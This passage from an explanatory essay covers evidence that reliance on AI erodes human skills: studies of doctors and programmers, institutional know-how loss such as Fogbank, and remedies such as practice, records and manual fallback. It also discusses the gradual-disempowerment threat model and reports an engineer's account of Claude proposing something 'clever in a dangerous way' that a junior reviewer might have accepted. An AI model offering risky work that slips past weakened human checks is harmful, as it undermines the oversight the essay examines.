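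The Norwegian trial is the stronger of the two because its comparison was planned in advance and it included more examinations. But several of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and they might have improved over those months anyway. The two results may also be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital planning to switch its software off for months, but after a sudden failure doctors would have to work unaided before their skills had time to recover.

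A Japanese study followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in how well they worked without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study team included developers of the AI software.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised experiment done through Anthropic's fellowship programme, gave 52 programmers two tasks with a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete answer. On a quiz everyone then took without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper itself reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest in debugging, the skill people most need for checking a machine's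 code. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, and finished almost as quickly. But Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these approaches, so the second group may have been more interested in learning.

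Randomisation makes this good evidence that AI assistance reduced what people learned during the task. It is weak evidence about careers, because the session took about an hour and the quiz followed immediately. A programmer who learned less that day might catch up the next time she used the library. However, Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which need even less involvement from the user.

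Schools show a similar pattern. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Compared with other students, those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor got 48% better grades in practice but 17% worse grades in an exam without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version of the tutor designed to support learning largely removed the harm.

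Not every experiment finds harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people solved a problem with or without AI and then answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and less educated participants did slightly better. But the questions were about the problem they had just solved, so they tested understanding of that problem more than the ability to solve another.

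There is better evidence that beginners learn less when AI does the work than that experts lose their skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that research on earlier technologies mostly points against lasting harm. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better workplace test, in which teams would get an AI tool in random order and be checked regularly on how well they work without it. Researchers could then separate lost skill from changes that affected all the teams.

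### Know-how that an organisation forgot

In the 1970s and 1980s a plant in Tennessee made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for American nuclear warheads. Production ended, and the government later closed the plant. Around 2000 it decided to refurbish one of the warheads and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

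Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as well as they could, but the product had faults. According to a 2009 article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, this was because modern cleaning methods removed an essential impurity that the original raw material had contained. The original workers had never known it was essential. Fixing production cost about $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by about a year.

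Better records would have helped, but they could not have contained a fact that nobody knew. The plant had worked because people kept doing the same thing. Fogbank is also encouraging, because the engineers recovered the process and came to understand it better than their predecessors had. They still had samples of the old material, plenty of money and expert colleagues in related fields.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had already asked whether a country could forget how to design the weapons themselves. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they drew on interviews with American weapons designers. Computer programs simplified the physics, so designers had to judge when to trust a prediction, a skill they had learned by comparing predictions with test explosions. The United States stopped testing in 1992. MacKenzie and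 Spinardi argued that if nobody designed weapons for a generation, a country that wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them, even if it still had the documents.

They supported this with the history of how the bomb spread. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet took four years after the war to test a copy. A lack of know-how only partly explains the delay, because the Soviets also had to produce the plutonium. In the 1960s an American laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible one. So people can probably reinvent a simple bomb from books, while a reliable modern warhead depends more on experience.

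### How a group can lose a skill without anyone forgetting it

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich described another way to lose know-how, in which everybody tries to pass it on. His model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) works like this:

1. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one.
2. Most copies are worse than the original, because the skill is hard to learn.
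3. Now and then a learner does better than the teacher, through luck or a good idea.
4. The next generation copies that person, so the skill improves.
5. In a small group, such learners are rare. Usually even the best copy falls short, and the skill declines from one generation to the next.

The average change in skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much copies vary. Skill grows only if N is large enough to make the result positive. The group needs about 83 learners if α is five times β, about 616 if it is seven times β, and about 4,550 if it is nine times β. A small group can therefore keep simple skills while it loses difficult ones.

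Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its people once made bone tools but had stopped by about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than mainland Australians. Henrich argued that a few thousand isolated people were too few to keep up difficult skills.

Other researchers dispute this. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited their environment, so they may have given up other tools because they didn't need them. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that the model depends on everyone copying the single best person, which people often don't do, and that the archaeological evidence linking population to technology is weak. Experiments give the mechanism some support. Maxime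 Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2 to 16 people learn to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at keeping the harder skill.

The model is therefore more convincing as a description of how a skill can fade than as a history of Tasmania. For modern technology, N would be the number of people who seriously try to learn a skill, not the number who use the product. Recordings and textbooks reduce α by making copying more accurate, so a modern profession can probably survive with fewer learners than a group without writing.

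### Who will be the next experts?

Companies may train fewer people without meaning to, because junior staff usually learn by doing simpler work that a senior colleague checks, and this is the work AI does best.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University looked for effects of AI on jobs in records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. From late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers' August 2026 update put the gap for young workers at 19% but found no widespread displacement.

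Critics point out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford researchers compared jobs within the same company, which should rule out causes that affected the whole company equally, and they also found the pattern outside the technology industry. But a company short of money might cut junior programmers before other staff for reasons unrelated to AI. In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025). Their data end in 2024 and are mostly averages across all ages, so a decline among the youngest might not show up.

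Even a large fall in hiring would take years to reduce the number of experts. Suppose people work in a profession for 30 years and spend the first ten becoming experts. If companies halved their hiring today, the number of experts would stay the same for ten years, then fall by 2.5% of its original level each year until it had halved after 30 years. A company that noticed the shortage in year 15 and hired more people would get the first additional experts in year 25. If AI could do the experts' work by then, the shortage would matter less for getting the work done, but fewer people would be able to check it.

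*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests that the effect may be uneven. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Practice habits associated with AI use were linked to slower improvement among most users, but not among those connected with elite competitions. The study inferred AI use from behaviour and found only a correlation. If the effect is real, a profession might keep its best people and lose much of the group just below them.

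### What Anthropic's staff say

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. According to *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, some worried about losing deeper technical skills. One engineer said that finding a fault used to mean reading a lot of unrelated code, which gradually taught you how the whole system worked, whereas Claude now goes straight to the fault. Another said that junior colleagues asked coworkers fewer questions because they asked Claude instead.

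Several worried more about supervising Claude than about their own careers, because judging its work required skills they might be losing. One said Claude had proposed something that was clever in a dangerous way and that a less experienced engineer might have accepted.

Others said they were learning faster and could take on work outside their speciality. These are impressions, and METR's experiments on speed showed that people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work. Agents in late 2026 also do much more by themselves than they did when Anthropic held its interviews, so staff probably see less of the code now.

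### When institutions need people less

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over society without a coup or an AI system turning against them. The economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well partly because people can steer them by choosing what to buy, whom to vote for and what to read. These institutions also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and artists, and that dependence would disappear if AI took over most of these roles.

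People's ability to steer would then weaken too, since people without wages have less to spend. Institutions could also weaken one another, for example if AI-written news changed what voters asked for. Like Winner's technological drift, this could happen without anyone wanting it.

The Australian welfare scheme Robodebt shows a small version of the problem. From 2016 the government used an automated calculation, with much less checking by officials, to claim that welfare recipients owed it money. The calculation assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight, which was often untrue, and recipients had to prove it wrong. The government unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. After legal challenges, it ended the scheme, paid people back and held a public inquiry, so courts and politics still worked, although slowly.

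Pensioners are a good counterexample to the argument. Most no longer work, yet rich countries spend a large share of their budgets on them because they vote and have legal rights. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that workers support pensions because they expect to become pensioners and have parents who already are, while AI systems and their owners would have neither reason. The dispute is about whether votes and property rights can protect people once nobody needs their work. There is little evidence either way, since no society has been in that position. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes a mechanism and gives historical analogies, but it does not measure how far the process has gone.

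### People have always relied on things they don't understand

Almost nobody can explain how their phone works, let alone make one, and this has not caused a disaster. In 1958 the economist Leonard Read pointed out that no single person knows how to make a pencil, because different people fell the tree, mine the graphite and make the paint. Dividing up knowledge like this is the main reason people are richer than their ancestors.

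The reply is good as long as somebody understands each part. A driver doesn't need to understand her engine if some mechanics do, if she can tell whether they have fixed it, and if she can go to another garage when they haven't. It also helps if cars break down one at a time.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The damage was large because so many organisations used the same product. Few of the people affected understood the software, but the damage was temporary because enough people knew what to do. CrowdStrike's engineers identified the fault and withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, and technicians around the world then repaired many of the machines by hand.

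Advanced AI meets these conditions less well. Even its developers don't fully understand the models they build, and users often can't tell a good answer from one that only sounds right. Many companies also use the same few models, so a fault could affect them all at once. But developers still know how to train a model and can go back to an earlier version. The reply would fail completely only if they lost those abilities too.

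### Practice, records and working by hand

Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or providing a simulator if that was impractical. Operators may want manual control anyway. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch it to manual.

The same could work for programmers. If agents let an engineer produce four times as much, and she spent a tenth of her time working without them, her output would fall by 7.5%, from 4 to 3.7 times what it was before agents. A company might accept this to keep staff who can check a machine's work, but a competitor that skipped the practice would produce slightly more. Practising for a failure that rarely happens is also hard to justify. Bainbridge noted that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because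 they give people the least experience. Practice works only for failures that somebody can imagine, so she advised teaching general strategies for solving problems instead of fixed responses.

Better tools could make some separate practice unnecessary. The school experiment suggests that an AI tutor can help without doing all the work. A programming assistant could likewise ask a junior engineer to find a fault before showing it to her, though she would probably switch this feature off when she was in a hurry.

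**Records** take less work, and AI reduces that work further because an agent can describe every change it makes. They are most useful to people who already know the field. Bainbridge thought that people would neither understand nor remember much of what they were taught in a classroom without practical exercises. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow written procedures and then rely on their intelligence when the procedures ran out. Records may also have unnoticed gaps if nobody has tried to use them. One way to find these gaps would be to have a team that has never done the work try it from the records while the experts are still available to correct mistakes.

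**Manual fallback** means keeping a way to do the job without the machine. In December 2015 hackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours by sending workers to operate the substation switches by hand. This was possible because the switches could still be worked manually and the workers knew how. A more modern grid might have been harder to recover.

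A fallback can be useful even if it does less than the automated system. A hospital that can treat only emergencies on paper records is much better off than one that can treat nobody. But some technologies, such as chip design, have no manual version to return to. The realistic fallback for chip design is an older tool or a second supplier, which somebody has to keep paying for and using while the better one still works.
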